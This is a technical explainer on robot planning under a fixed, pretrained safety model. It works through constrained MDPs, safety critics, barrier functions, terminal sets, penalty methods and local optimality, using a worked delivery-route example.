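# Planning with a pretrained safety model to find locally optimal, safe policies

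## Planning under a learned safety model that no longer changes

Planning with a pretrained safety model is a two-phase way of controlling robots and other automated agents. In the first phase, a learning algorithm fits a safety model, a function that scores how dangerous a state, an action or a whole plan is. Training then stops, and the model is frozen, meaning that it does not change during the second phase. In that phase, a planner, an algorithm that compares possible action sequences by predicting their results, searches the plans that the safety model allows for a good way to do some task. The resulting plan is usually only locally optimal, meaning that no permitted change within some limited set of alternatives would improve it. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of the idea, proposing to learn safety on one set of tasks and reuse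 it on others.

### The decision problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a car's position, heading and speed. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, possibly with some randomness. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Safety problems add a cost, a number that measures harm or rule violations. Subtracting the cost from the reward would let enough progress outweigh a crash, so most of this literature keeps the two separate and sets an upper limit on the cost.

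The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write it for any number of costs; with a single cost it reads

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

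Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost, and d is the limit. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. If the cost is 1 for a failure that ends the run and 0 otherwise, and γ equals 1, the expected cost is the probability of failing.

For example, a delivery robot can choose among three routes, and its probability of failure must not exceed 0.05. The return is the total reward for the trip.

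| Route | Return | True probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 8 | 0.02 |
| C | 5 | 0.001 |

Route A has the highest return but exceeds the limit. B and C both stay within it, and B has the higher return of the two, so a planner with an exact safety model chooses B. The CMDP permits a slightly higher return because its limit applies only to the average. A robot that took A with probability 1/6 and B otherwise would fail with a probability of exactly 0.05 and have an average return of about 8.33 per trip. A planner that checks each route separately excludes such mixtures.

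*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious objection to averages, which is that a policy can meet its limit on expected cost and still suffer a rare catastrophe on an individual run. The paper requires a failure probability of exactly zero. None of the three routes would meet that requirement, and a designer who adopts the CMDP has already accepted some failures before introducing any learned model.

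### What the planner consults

To compare plans, a planner has to predict where each one leads. It does this with a dynamics model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The dynamics model can be a hand-written simulator or a learned model, called a world model, which often represents states in a compressed form called a latent. The planner runs each candidate sequence of actions through the model one step at a time and scores the predicted result.

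*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a typical setup. Its planner runs the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best few and samples again around those. It draws 300 samples, each five actions long, and receives its goal as an encoded image. The robot executes all five actions before planning again, unless a safety check forces it to brake, in which case it replans earlier. *SafeDreamer* (2023) replans more often, at every decision step. Replanning keeps small prediction errors from building up over a long journey, since each new plan starts from a fresh observation. It doesn't correct the models, however, so a planner using a wrong model may well repeat the same mistake each time it replans.

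An agent can also use a world model to learn a policy from imagined experience, and may no longer query the model once deployed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes this use from planning, and also stresses the difference between predicting futures and evaluating them. In one of its examples, a robot approaches a half-hidden obstacle, but its internal state no longer includes the obstacle's position. The model then predicts a clear path and the planner selects it. Even a flawless safety model would not have helped, because it would have evaluated an incorrect prediction.

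A planner draws on a task reward, a dynamics model and a safety model, and an error in any of them can spoil the plan. Systems differ in which of these they hold fixed. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) freeze an image encoder, a policy that proposes plans and a world model. They then train a small separate network, the risk head, to predict rule violations from the latent states that the world model predicts. If the proposed plan scores below the risk threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the system searches for a nearby plan that scores below the threshold.

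The safety model may contain information that the planner's own dynamics model lacks. In *C-MCTS* (2023), by Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, the planner uses a fast but rather inaccurate simulator because a better one would be too slow to run during operation. The safety model is trained beforehand with the better simulator, and the planner prunes search branches that this model rates unsafe. Mootz and colleagues instead use their safety model as a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and, in this case, replaces rejected actions with braking.

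### Four kinds of safety model

The simplest safety model is a classifier trained on states labelled safe or unsafe. It classifies each state on its own. A car travelling at full speed a metre from a wall has not yet collided, so a collision classifier labels this state safe, and the planner has to predict the crash by simulating the next second.

A safety critic estimates the future cost, or the probability of failure, if the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows a particular policy. It is trained using a recursion in which the danger of an action equals the danger of failing now plus the discounted danger of whatever comes next. Discounting lowers the score for distant failures, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a certain crash ten steps away scores only about 0.35. The score also depends on the policy that generated the data. Srinivasan and colleagues point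 out that a cautious action looks risky when reckless ones follow it in the training runs.

A reachability value answers a different question, namely how close to failure the system must come even if it does everything it can to stay safe. The definition in Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, starts from a margin l(s), which is negative in failure states and zero or positive elsewhere, and takes

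$$V(s)=\sup_{\mathbf{u}}\;\min_{t\ge 0}\; l(s_t),$$

where **u** ranges over all possible sequences of controls. The minimum picks out the worst moment of a run and the supremum picks the most cautious way of driving. If V(s) is negative, no sequence of controls avoids failure from s. In their example of a car on a race track, the region with a non-negative value shrinks inwards from the track's edges as speed rises, since a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. A positive value promises only that some escape exists. The agent still needs a backup policy, a policy meant only to keep or bring the system to safety, that can find the escape in time.

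The fourth kind, the barrier function, is a score h that is zero or positive inside a safe region. At every state in the region, some action must keep h's rate of change at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The agent may approach the edge of the region, but the maximum speed allowed falls with h and reaches zero at the edge. Designers can choose any function that meets this condition, whereas each problem has exactly one reachability value. However, the resulting safe region is often smaller than the largest possible one.

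In control theory, the last two are certificates, which guarantee safety if the function satisfies its definition and the dynamics model is correct. For a system with few state variables, a computer can solve for the reachability value on a grid. This is infeasible for camera images and many-jointed robots, so engineers train a neural network to approximate the function, and the safety proof no longer holds. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a reachability-based safety critic, describes the result as a practical estimate because of the discount factor used in training and the ordinary error of fitting a network.

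### Why stop training it

A safety model needs examples of danger to learn from, and it makes sense to collect them where failures do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues list simulation, slow-moving robots, sessions with a human present, and old records such as those of car accidents. Simulators can also stage rare events on demand, which Parthasarathy and colleagues exploit. Once the agent is at work, examples become scarce, and the better the safety components work, the fewer failures they have to learn from. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) keep both their failure-predicting world model and their recovery policy (another name for a backup policy) fixed while a robot arm continues learning its task. They don't fine-tune the recovery policy because the online phase provides too little failure data.

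A safety model can also be reused for tasks other than the one it was trained on. A walking robot needs to avoid tipping over whether it is carrying parcels or inspecting pipes. *CrossSafe* (2026) uses data from 25 pairings of task and robot body to train a filter that works across them. Reuse helps most when failures are hard to collect, because they can be collected once instead of for every task.

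The remaining reason is that if one network learns both the task and the safety rule, the updates to its weights can conflict. Deng and colleagues cite this interference as a reason for training the risk head separately. A fixed filter also simplifies the theory. Oh and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary task in a world where dangerous actions have safe effects. Their theorem assumes that the filter does not change over time. The architecture for autonomous AI that Yann LeCun proposed while at Meta is partly similar. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes an "immutable (not trainable)" module that computes immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent, and a trainable critic that predicts future discomfort. The similarity is only partial because the fixed module is hard-wired and the critic keeps learning.

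Freezing the safety model stops the task learner from changing it, but a planner can still find the places where the model is wrong without access to its weights.

Many published systems that separate safety from the task do not freeze the safety model. *FAITH* trains its task policy on reward alone and puts safety in separate modules, but its safety critic keeps learning from new data as the task policy changes. Results from such systems show what separation can achieve, but they provide little evidence about how well a safety model works after its training ends.

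### What freezing costs

When a safety model no longer changes, errors that turn up later go uncorrected. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 simulated runs of a car and then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. A reachability value learned inside that world model still reflected the distance the car covered per step in training, so it rated the car as safe for too long and the car hit an obstacle. The car also collided when using two other filters that adjust themselves by indirect signs of trouble. Cao and Bansal's method compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow and, when the gap grows, takes the lowest safety value over a wider set of nearby states. This changes how the filter uses the value function from moment to moment without changing the value function itself.

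According to *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), safety functions built beforehand in general have the same problem, coping badly when the dynamics change after deployment. Safety requirements can also change while the dynamics stay the same. For example, a household might decide that its robot must keep away from the stove, but a filter trained only to prevent spills would not enforce that. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) states that a new definition of failure typically means redesigning or retraining the filter.

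The three routes show how a fixed error in the safety model affects a plan. Suppose the model rates B at 0.08 instead of 0.02. This is a false refusal, the rejection of something safe. The planner discards B along with A and takes C, which is safe but returns 5 units instead of 8. Suppose instead that the model is right about B but rates A at 0.03. All three routes are then permitted, and the planner takes A because it has the highest return. This is a false acceptance, the approval of something unsafe. The robot travels with a failure probability of 0.20, four times the limit, so the plan is infeasible, but it passes every check because the checks use the safety model's estimate.

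Many errors would not have changed the planner's choice. If the model rated C at 0.04, it would be wrong by a factor of 40, but the planner would still take B. An error does damage only when it moves a route across the limit and the planner's choice depends on that route, so a safety model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how safe the chosen plans will be.

Repetition makes the false acceptance worse. Over ten independent trips, the chance of at least one failure is about 89 per cent by route A and about 18 per cent by route B. With a frozen model, the robot still takes A on the tenth trip. If the model kept learning, there would be a good chance of correcting its error about A. The false refusal is harder to correct through further learning, because a robot that never takes B collects no evidence that B is safe.

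## Theory: when a fixed safety model keeps a plan safe

A safety model only produces scores, so a proof of safety has to cover the rule that turns those scores into permitted actions. Srinivasan and colleagues provide a simple rule and a proof for Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), their method for transferring a safety critic from an easier task to a harder one.

### The critic's equation and the mask

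SQRL needs only one kind of label, an indicator I(s) that equals 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise. Failure ends the run. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, follows policy π afterwards and fails k steps later. That run counts as γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor, and a run without a failure counts as zero. The critic's score Q(s,a) is the average over all possible runs. If s is already a failure, k is 0 and the score is 1. Otherwise every run passes through some next state s′, from which the failure is one step nearer, so a factor of γ comes out of the average:

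$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

This is the critic's Bellman equation, where P gives the probability of each next state. A training algorithm computes the right-hand side from recorded transitions using the current network, then adjusts the network until the left-hand side matches.

The discount is there partly because setting γ below 1 makes the correct scores the equation's only solution. With γ equal to 1, a critic that scores every action as 1 satisfies the equation, however safe the world is. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) analyses a yes-or-no version of the undiscounted equation and finds that it has solutions besides the correct one.

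The critic then masks the policy. For a threshold ε,

$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q(s,a)\le\varepsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Actions that score above the threshold get zero probability, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. In practice, SQRL samples a batch of actions, discards those above the threshold and picks from the rest. If none are left, it takes the action with the lowest score, which may still be dangerous. A planner can apply the same test to prune branches of its search.

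### SQRL's guarantee

The theorem states that every policy the agent tries while learning the new task has an expected discounted failure cost below ε. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The critic's score is exactly right for every state and action the agent has experienced.
2. If an action can lead straight to a failure state, it does so with a probability greater than ε.
3. The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that occur in the new task.
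4. In every state that is not a failure, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another such state.

The proof is by contradiction. To fail, the agent must at some point take an action that leads directly to failure. The second assumption implies that this action fails with probability greater than ε, so an exact critic scores it above ε and the mask removes it before the agent can choose it.

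The proof relies mostly on the second assumption, which describes a world without small accident risks, where the masked agent would never fail at all. The assumption is also slightly too weak for the proof, because the critic discounts even failures at the next step. With SQRL's default discount (γ) of 0.7 and threshold (ε) of 0.1, an action with a 12 per cent chance of immediate failure satisfies the assumption. But if the action carries no later risk, it scores only 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, so the mask allows it. The assumption should require a probability above ε/γ, here about 14 per cent.

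The fourth assumption excludes states where every action leads to failure, such as the moment before an unavoidable crash. But a one per cent chance of survival is enough to satisfy it, and the mask would still reject every action in that case. An appendix adds the condition the proof depends on, that the policy can always choose some action scoring below the threshold.

Now suppose the critic may score an action up to δ too low. The agent may then fail to remove the fatal action, because an action with a true score just above ε can pass. Lowering the threshold to ε − δ fixes this, provided that δ bounds the error for every action the agent considers, not just the average error.

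A change in the dynamics requires a larger margin. Suppose the probability of any set of next states differs from its value in pretraining by at most η. The scores can then be wrong by up to γη/(1 − γ), because the difference recurs at every step. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the margin is 0.09. This exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the corrected mask would reject everything.

### The SQRL experiments

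Srinivasan and colleagues state that their experiments do not meet the four assumptions. They tested SQRL in three simulations, using a learned policy instead of a planner. In the first, an agent with noisy movements could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route. With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time during learning. It took the longer route when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2.

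In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time with a critic and roughly three times as often without one. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than in pretraining. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method compared, but the learner without a critic did better at the task.

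The critic was probably frozen in these results, though the paper isn't entirely clear about this. The pseudocode for the second phase, which is the most specific description, updates only the policy and two weighting terms. But a corollary refers to the "current" critic of each successive policy, and the discussion of related work describes a safety layer that adapts alongside the policy. The results are early evidence that a critic can transfer to a modestly harder version of its own task, but they don't show what happens when a planner searches against it.

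### The policy behind the score

SQRL's theory defines π in the Bellman equation as the masked policy, since the mask will also restrict later actions. The implementation instead computes training targets with the unmasked policy, because early in training the critic overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions. The trained critic therefore probably overestimates the risk of following the masked policy.

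The opposite error is worse. Suppose a robot walks beside a ditch, and each step along the edge carries an independent 1 per cent chance of falling in. The critic's training policy was cautious and always moved away from the edge at once. With a discount of 0.9, the critic scores one step along the edge at 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which is correct for a robot that then moves away. A planner with a threshold of 0.05 permits the step. At the next position the score is again 0.009, and the planner permits another. After 100 steps, the chance that the robot has fallen in is

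$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63 .$$

Every score was exactly right for the policy it was computed for. The appendix to the SQRL paper argues that a masked policy is at least as safe as the policy the critic evaluates, but the ditch is a counterexample unless the second assumption rules it out. To keep the total risk over 100 steps below 5 per cent, a planner has to add up the risks along the whole plan, which leaves about 0.05 per cent for each step.

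Discounting causes a separate problem. Suppose that failure is certain, but 30 steps away. With a discount of 0.9, the score is

$$0.9^{30}\approx 0.042,$$

which passes a threshold of 0.05. Two steps later the score reaches 0.052 and the mask starts to reject actions. If the robot could have turned back at 30 steps but not at 28, the rejection comes too late. At SQRL's default settings, a certain failure seven steps away scores 0.082 and passes. Some users have chosen even shorter-sighted critics. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, ran SQRL as a baseline on a simulated one-legged hopper with a discount of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, so a certain fall three steps ahead passes. A discount of 0.99 would raise the 30-step score to 0.74.

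The training data also depend on the policy that collected them. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot whose cautious training policy may never grasp a bag. The critic then has almost no data on dragging the bag across a table, the kind of action it must judge once the robot has a task. Filters can also corrupt the data if they replace an action but the log keeps the original proposal, because the recorded next state then results from the replacement. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains its critic on the action the robot executed.

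Some critics score only states, so they need a dynamics model to predict where an action leads. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compared such a critic with one that scores the state and action together. On rough simulated terrain with strong pushes, the state-only critic did worse. Errors in its dynamics model made the shield intervene needlessly in some cases and miss imminent failures in others.

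### Safety beyond the planning horizon

A planner that simulates the next N steps does not check what happens after them. If the car speeding towards a wall would hit it only after step N, the simulated plan contains no collision. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a few steps ahead, executes the first action and plans again. The standard remedy in MPC is to require every plan to end in a terminal safe set S. This set must be control invariant, which means that from each state in S, some allowed action leads to a state in S.

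Together these conditions give recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. Suppose the planner has found actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that lead through the states x₁, …, x_N, with x_N in S. The robot executes u₀ and arrives at x₁. The remaining actions still lead to x_N, and because S is invariant, some further action keeps the state in S. Adding that action gives a new N-step plan that satisfies every constraint, although the planner may find a better one. The same argument applies at every later step.

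If S is learned, the further action may not exist. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari et al., 2026) states that all the guarantees are lost unless the set is exactly invariant, and that choosing a smaller set does not restore them. For example, an aeroplane that cannot hover can still circle over open ground for ever, so the circle is an invariant set. If a quarter of the circle is removed from the set, every remaining position is still safe, but the aeroplane cannot stay within the set.

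Lunardi and colleagues measured how far a learned set was from being invariant. Their set came from a neural network, trained beforehand and then fixed, that estimates how fast a robot arm can move in a given posture and still stop. They sampled 100,000 states near the set's edge, where violations are most likely. The solver could not satisfy the invariance condition for 0.91 per cent of them.

They also proved recursive feasibility under a weaker condition. The planner solves several versions of its problem in parallel, each requiring the arm to be in S at a different step, and uses the solution that reaches S latest. The arm may leave S in the meantime, as long as the planner can always find a solution with a later visit before that step arrives. The solver failed to confirm this condition for only 0.02 per cent of the sampled states, well below 0.91 per cent, but the theorem requires zero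 failures.

A smaller set can guarantee a safe stop. If S contains only states from which the arm can come to rest without a collision, and the computer finds the stopping movement in time, the arm can abandon its task safely even when no further plan exists. Lunardi and colleagues obtain such a set by reducing the permitted speed by a fixed percentage. They tested a receding-constraint planner, which moves the required visit to S along the plan as time passes, in 400 simulated reaching tasks with plans of 45 steps. It failed less than 2 per cent of the time once the speed reduction exceeded 30 per cent. As the reduction increased over the range they tested, the planner's movements went from about 15 to 18 per cent worse than the best possible movement, measured by the task's objective. A planner that required the arm to be at rest at the end of every plan never failed, but its movements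 were always more than 30 per cent worse than the best possible.

An error in the dynamics model breaks an earlier step of the proof, because the robot arrives near x₁ rather than at it, and the rest of the old plan may no longer lead to S. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) uses a tube to fix this for linear systems. The tube is a region around the predicted path wide enough to contain the real path. The terminal set must be invariant for the idealised model, and the planner must leave room around it for the tube. The margin is therefore the width of the tube, which depends on the largest error that can build up while a controller corrects for it.

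The method in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) does not depend on a learned safe set being correct. It trains a backup policy in a first phase and keeps it fixed in the second. Before allowing an action, the system simulates the backup policy to check that it could still bring the robot to a small region, around a resting point, where a conventional controller is provably safe. A badly trained backup policy fails this check more often, so the system refuses more safe actions, but the safety proof still holds. Because the check is a simulation, the method assumes that the dynamics are known exactly.

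### The barrier condition

A barrier function h, zero or positive in the safe region, can also enforce invariance one step at a time. Let f(x,u) be the next state, and let α now be a number above 0 and at most 1. The discrete-time barrier condition requires an action u with

$$h\big(f(x,u)\big)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,h(x).$$

If h(x) is zero or positive, the right-hand side is too, so the next state is also in the region. Applying the condition t times gives h(x_t) ≥ (1 − α)ᵗ h(x₀), which never falls below zero. If h is the distance to a wall and α = 0.1, the robot may cover at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step.

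The proof requires that every state in the region has a suitable action and that h is negative at every real failure. A trained network may meet both requirements on its training data but violate them elsewhere. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (Yin, So et al., 2025) uses a learned barrier function of this kind in a planner called Neural Shield VIMPC, and notes that verifying such a function can be intractable.

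The dynamics model can also be wrong. Suppose its prediction of the next state is off by at most e, and h changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. The planner then checks the condition at the predicted state, while the real value of h may be lower by Le. At the edge of the region, where h is zero, the robot can step outside. These errors add up, but the condition also pulls the robot back in, so they level off at a limit. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that the region the robot really stays in is the larger one where

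$$h(x)\;\ge\;-\frac{L\,e}{\alpha}.$$

If the model is wrong by up to 2 centimetres per step, L is 1 and α is 0.1, the robot can end up 20 centimetres past the line. An engineer who knows this can draw the line 20 centimetres in front of the wall.

Another repair is to demand more at each step. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) subtracts a margin c from the predicted value of h before checking the condition. If the real value falls short of the prediction by no more than c, the real condition holds. An error in the learned function can go into the same margin. Suppose the learned h is never more than δ away from a true barrier function. The error enters once at the next state and again, reduced by the factor 1 − α, at the current one, so the total margin must be

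$$c\;=\;L\,e+(2-\alpha)\,\delta .$$

With the same numbers and δ = 1 centimetre, c is 3.9 centimetres. Near the edge, the robot now has to move inwards by up to c at every step. There may be no action that does this, so an engineer has to establish separately that one exists.

Both margins assume bounds that hold everywhere the planner might go, but tests of a neural network usually measure average error. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) adds terms that scale with the error in the model's estimated parameters, so a better estimate allows a smaller margin. Conformal thresholds are computed from held-out data and replace the worst-case bound with a probabilistic guarantee.

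Even an exact barrier function h protects only what it measures. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) show in *When are safety filters safe?* that, in continuous-time systems, a filter can keep h positive forever while making other parts of the state grow without limit. They derive conditions that prevent this and recommend checking them before using a barrier filter.

### Penalties instead of constraints

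Masks, terminal sets and barrier conditions exclude plans outright. The alternative is to permit every plan and subtract a penalty for failure. Thomas and colleagues work out how large this penalty must be for Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), where a failed agent stays failed and receives a reward of −C at every step from then on. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but every sequence of actions leads to one. Their main assumption is that the agent fails within H* steps of entering any irrecoverable state.

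Let rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An agent that makes an unsafe move can at best collect r_max for H* steps and then −C for ever. An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min for ever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the safe action always has the higher value if

$$C\;>\;\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.99 and an H* of 10, any C above about 0.11 is enough. With a discount of 0.9 and an H* of 30, C must exceed 22.6, because the penalty is discounted by the same factor of 0.042 that caused the critic to miss the distant failure. If some failures can take arbitrarily long to occur, no finite C is guaranteed to work.

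The comparison assumes correct values, which requires correct dynamics. When the model is imperfect, Thomas and colleagues have it predict a set of possible next states and let the agent plan for the worst of them. The safety proof holds if the set always contains the true next state and some action's worst-case value is at least that of receiving r_min forever. The size of the predicted set is the margin. If the true state falls outside the set, the value estimate may be too high, and an unsafe action can look better than a safe one. The theorem does not cover the practical version of SMBPO, which averages over several models because planning for the worst seemed to make exploration too cautious. SMBPO also has no frozen safety model, since it keeps refitting its dynamics models and the engineer specifies the failure states by hand.

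Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result. If the time to failure is bounded, every penalty above some finite size produces the same behaviour as a hard constraint. This holds only when the permitted risk is zero. The delivery robot's limit was a failure probability of 0.05, which allows route B (return 8, risk 0.02). A single penalty for failing makes A the best route if it is below about 11, B if it is between 11 and 158, and C if it is higher still. An engineer who picks a very large penalty for safety therefore loses route B, although B satisfies the limit. No penalty makes the planner prefer the mixture of A and B that the CMDP allows. At a penalty of about 11.1 the two routes have equal value, so the mixture is no better than taking A every time.

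An appendix to the SMBPO paper sketches an extension to random dynamics and runs into the same difficulty. The extension is meant to separate actions whose risk is below some level p from actions whose risk is at least p. The appendix derives one of its lower bounds on the penalty by dividing by qγᴴ − p, where q is a guaranteed probability of failing within H steps. Since q cannot exceed p, as the appendix notes, this divisor is always negative. Dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the stated bound does not follow. This is to be expected, because two actions with risks just below and just above p incur almost the same penalty, so their rewards determine which is preferred.

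The size of the penalty may not matter for a planner with a short horizon. If the failure lies beyond the last simulated step, the planner never subtracts the penalty, so it needs a critic or a terminal set to represent what comes later. One practical advantage of penalties is that a planner can still rank its options when no plan satisfies the constraint. Lunardi and colleagues tested a planner that heavily penalised plans for ending outside the learned terminal set. With plans of 30 steps or fewer, it failed more often than their three planners that enforced the set as a hard constraint and could stop the arm when no plan was available.

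## Theory: what a locally optimal safe policy is

A robot that never leaves its charging station would satisfy most of the safety conditions above, so a plan also needs a measure of how good it is. Papers on safe planning often call their result locally optimal, but the phrase has four meanings. It can refer to the best policy that uses only actions the safety model allows, a trajectory that no small feasible change improves, a plan that further replanning no longer changes, or the smallest correction that makes a proposed action safe. Each relates differently to the true optimum, the highest return any policy can achieve while actually satisfying the safety limit.

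### The best of what the safety model leaves

Let F be the set of plans that are safe in reality, and F̂ the set that the safety model permits. A planner that searches the whole of F̂ finds its best member, so the result is a global optimum of a restricted problem. If every plan in F̂ really is safe, the planner's loss compared with the true optimum is

$$\max_{F} R-\max_{\hat F} R ,$$

where R is the return. The loss is zero whenever the best safe plan survives, however many other safe plans the model refuses. In the delivery example, refusing C costs the robot nothing, while the false refusal of B costs it 3 units. If F̂ contains unsafe plans, the difference can be negative. A robot that wrongly takes A collects 10, which is 2 more than the best safe route, so a surprisingly high return may be a sign of a false acceptance.

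B is the true optimum if the failure probability must stay below 0.05 on every trip. Under a CMDP, which limits only the average, the best policy is the mixture of A and B described earlier. It takes A on one trip in six, as often as the limit allows, and returns about 8.33. Mixing A with C instead would return only about 6.2. A mask that checks each route separately removes A altogether and returns 8, which is 0.33 below the CMDP optimum even when the safety model is exact.

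A designer may still prefer the mask, which keeps the failure probability of every trip at 0.02. Under the mixture, one trip in six has a failure probability of 0.20, and the people who meet the robot on that trip get no benefit from the low average.

### A trajectory that no small change improves

There are too many long sequences of continuous actions to search them all, so many planners start from one plan and adjust it a little at a time. Suppose A, B and C pass through different gaps in a row of buildings. A planner that starts with C can smooth its corners, but any small shift towards B's gap runs into a wall. If it searches only near C, it stays at C and collects 5 instead of 8, even with perfect models and unlimited time. Local optimality in this sense doesn't limit how large the loss can be. Restarting from several different plans helps only if one of them is close enough to B.

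Solvers recognise such a plan by the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Let u stand for all the actions in the plan, and let g_i(u) be the i-th safety score minus its limit, so that the safety model permits u if every g_i(u) is zero or negative. The conditions require that a solution u* has multipliers μ_i with

$$\nabla R(u^*)=\sum_i\mu_i\nabla g_i(u^*),\qquad g_i(u^*)\le 0,\qquad \mu_i\ge 0,\qquad \mu_i\,g_i(u^*)=0 .$$

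A locally optimal safe plan respects every limit, and any small change that would raise the return to first order would also push some score past its limit. A limit that the plan doesn't reach has a multiplier of zero. For any other limit, the multiplier is the rate at which the return would rise if the engineer loosened that limit.

For example, a robot crosses a room at speed v and its return is 6v − v². The safety model permits speeds up to 2. Without the limit, the best speed would be 3. At the limit, the slope of the return is 6 − 2v = 2, so the multiplier is 2. Raising the limit by 0.1 should therefore add about 0.2 to the return, and the actual increase is from 8 to 8.19. If the limit were 4, the robot would choose a speed of 3 and the multiplier would be zero.

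If the return is a concave function and the permitted plans form a convex set, any plan that meets these conditions has the highest return of any permitted plan. Planning problems that use neural networks rarely have this structure. Without convexity, the conditions can hold even at a plan that a small change would improve, because they involve only first derivatives. A planner that samples action sequences, such as the cross-entropy method, does not check the conditions. It keeps the best sequence it drew, and a slightly different one may be better.

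### A plan that replanning no longer changes

Some controllers repeat a task many times and use earlier runs to plan the next. They have reached a fixed point when a run exactly repeats the one before. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) proves properties of such fixed points. It assumes that the robot always starts in the same state, the goal is a resting point, and the controller has an exact, deterministic model of the dynamics. The cost measures task performance, such as time or energy, and separate hard constraints enforce safety.

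The controller needs one successful run to begin with, which may be a poor one. For a racing car, a very slow lap will do. It stores every state from every successful run in a sampled safe set S. Each stored state is safe because a recorded sequence of actions led from it to the goal without breaking a constraint. The controller also records W(x), the lowest cost at which any run has finished from state x. During run j, it repeatedly solves

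$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}q(x_k,u_k)+W^{\,j-1}(x_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_N\in S^{\,j-1},$$

where q is the cost of one step and j − 1 marks data from earlier runs, and then executes the first action. The plan may leave the recorded paths for up to N steps as long as it ends on one of them. A recorded action always continues from there, which gives recursive feasibility.

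The same construction explains why the cost never rises from one run to the next. Let Jʲ be the real cost of run j and Pʲ the cost that the planner predicts at its start. The planner could simply copy the previous run by following its first N steps and paying the recorded cost of the rest, so Pʲ is at most Jʲ⁻¹. After each executed step, the planner can extend its old plan as in the proof of recursive feasibility, here with a recorded action. The predicted remaining cost therefore falls by at least the cost of the step just taken. Adding this up over the whole run shows that Jʲ is at most Pʲ, and so

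$$J^{\,j}\;\le\;P^{\,j}\;\le\;J^{\,j-1}.$$

This works even with a solver that finds only local optima, provided that each new plan is no worse than the extended old one.

A cost that never rises and never becomes negative must converge, but possibly to a value above the optimum. The optimality theorem assumes that the trajectories themselves converge and that the problem is strictly convex. It also assumes that, from each state on the final path, the robot can reach every point in a small region around the next state, and that it can reach that next state from a small region around the current one. Under these assumptions, every stretch of the final path is the lowest-cost way to get from its first state to its last. For non-convex problems, Rosolia and Borrelli remark that the proof could be modified to show local optimality if all local optima are strict, meaning better than everything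 near them, but they don't carry out that proof.

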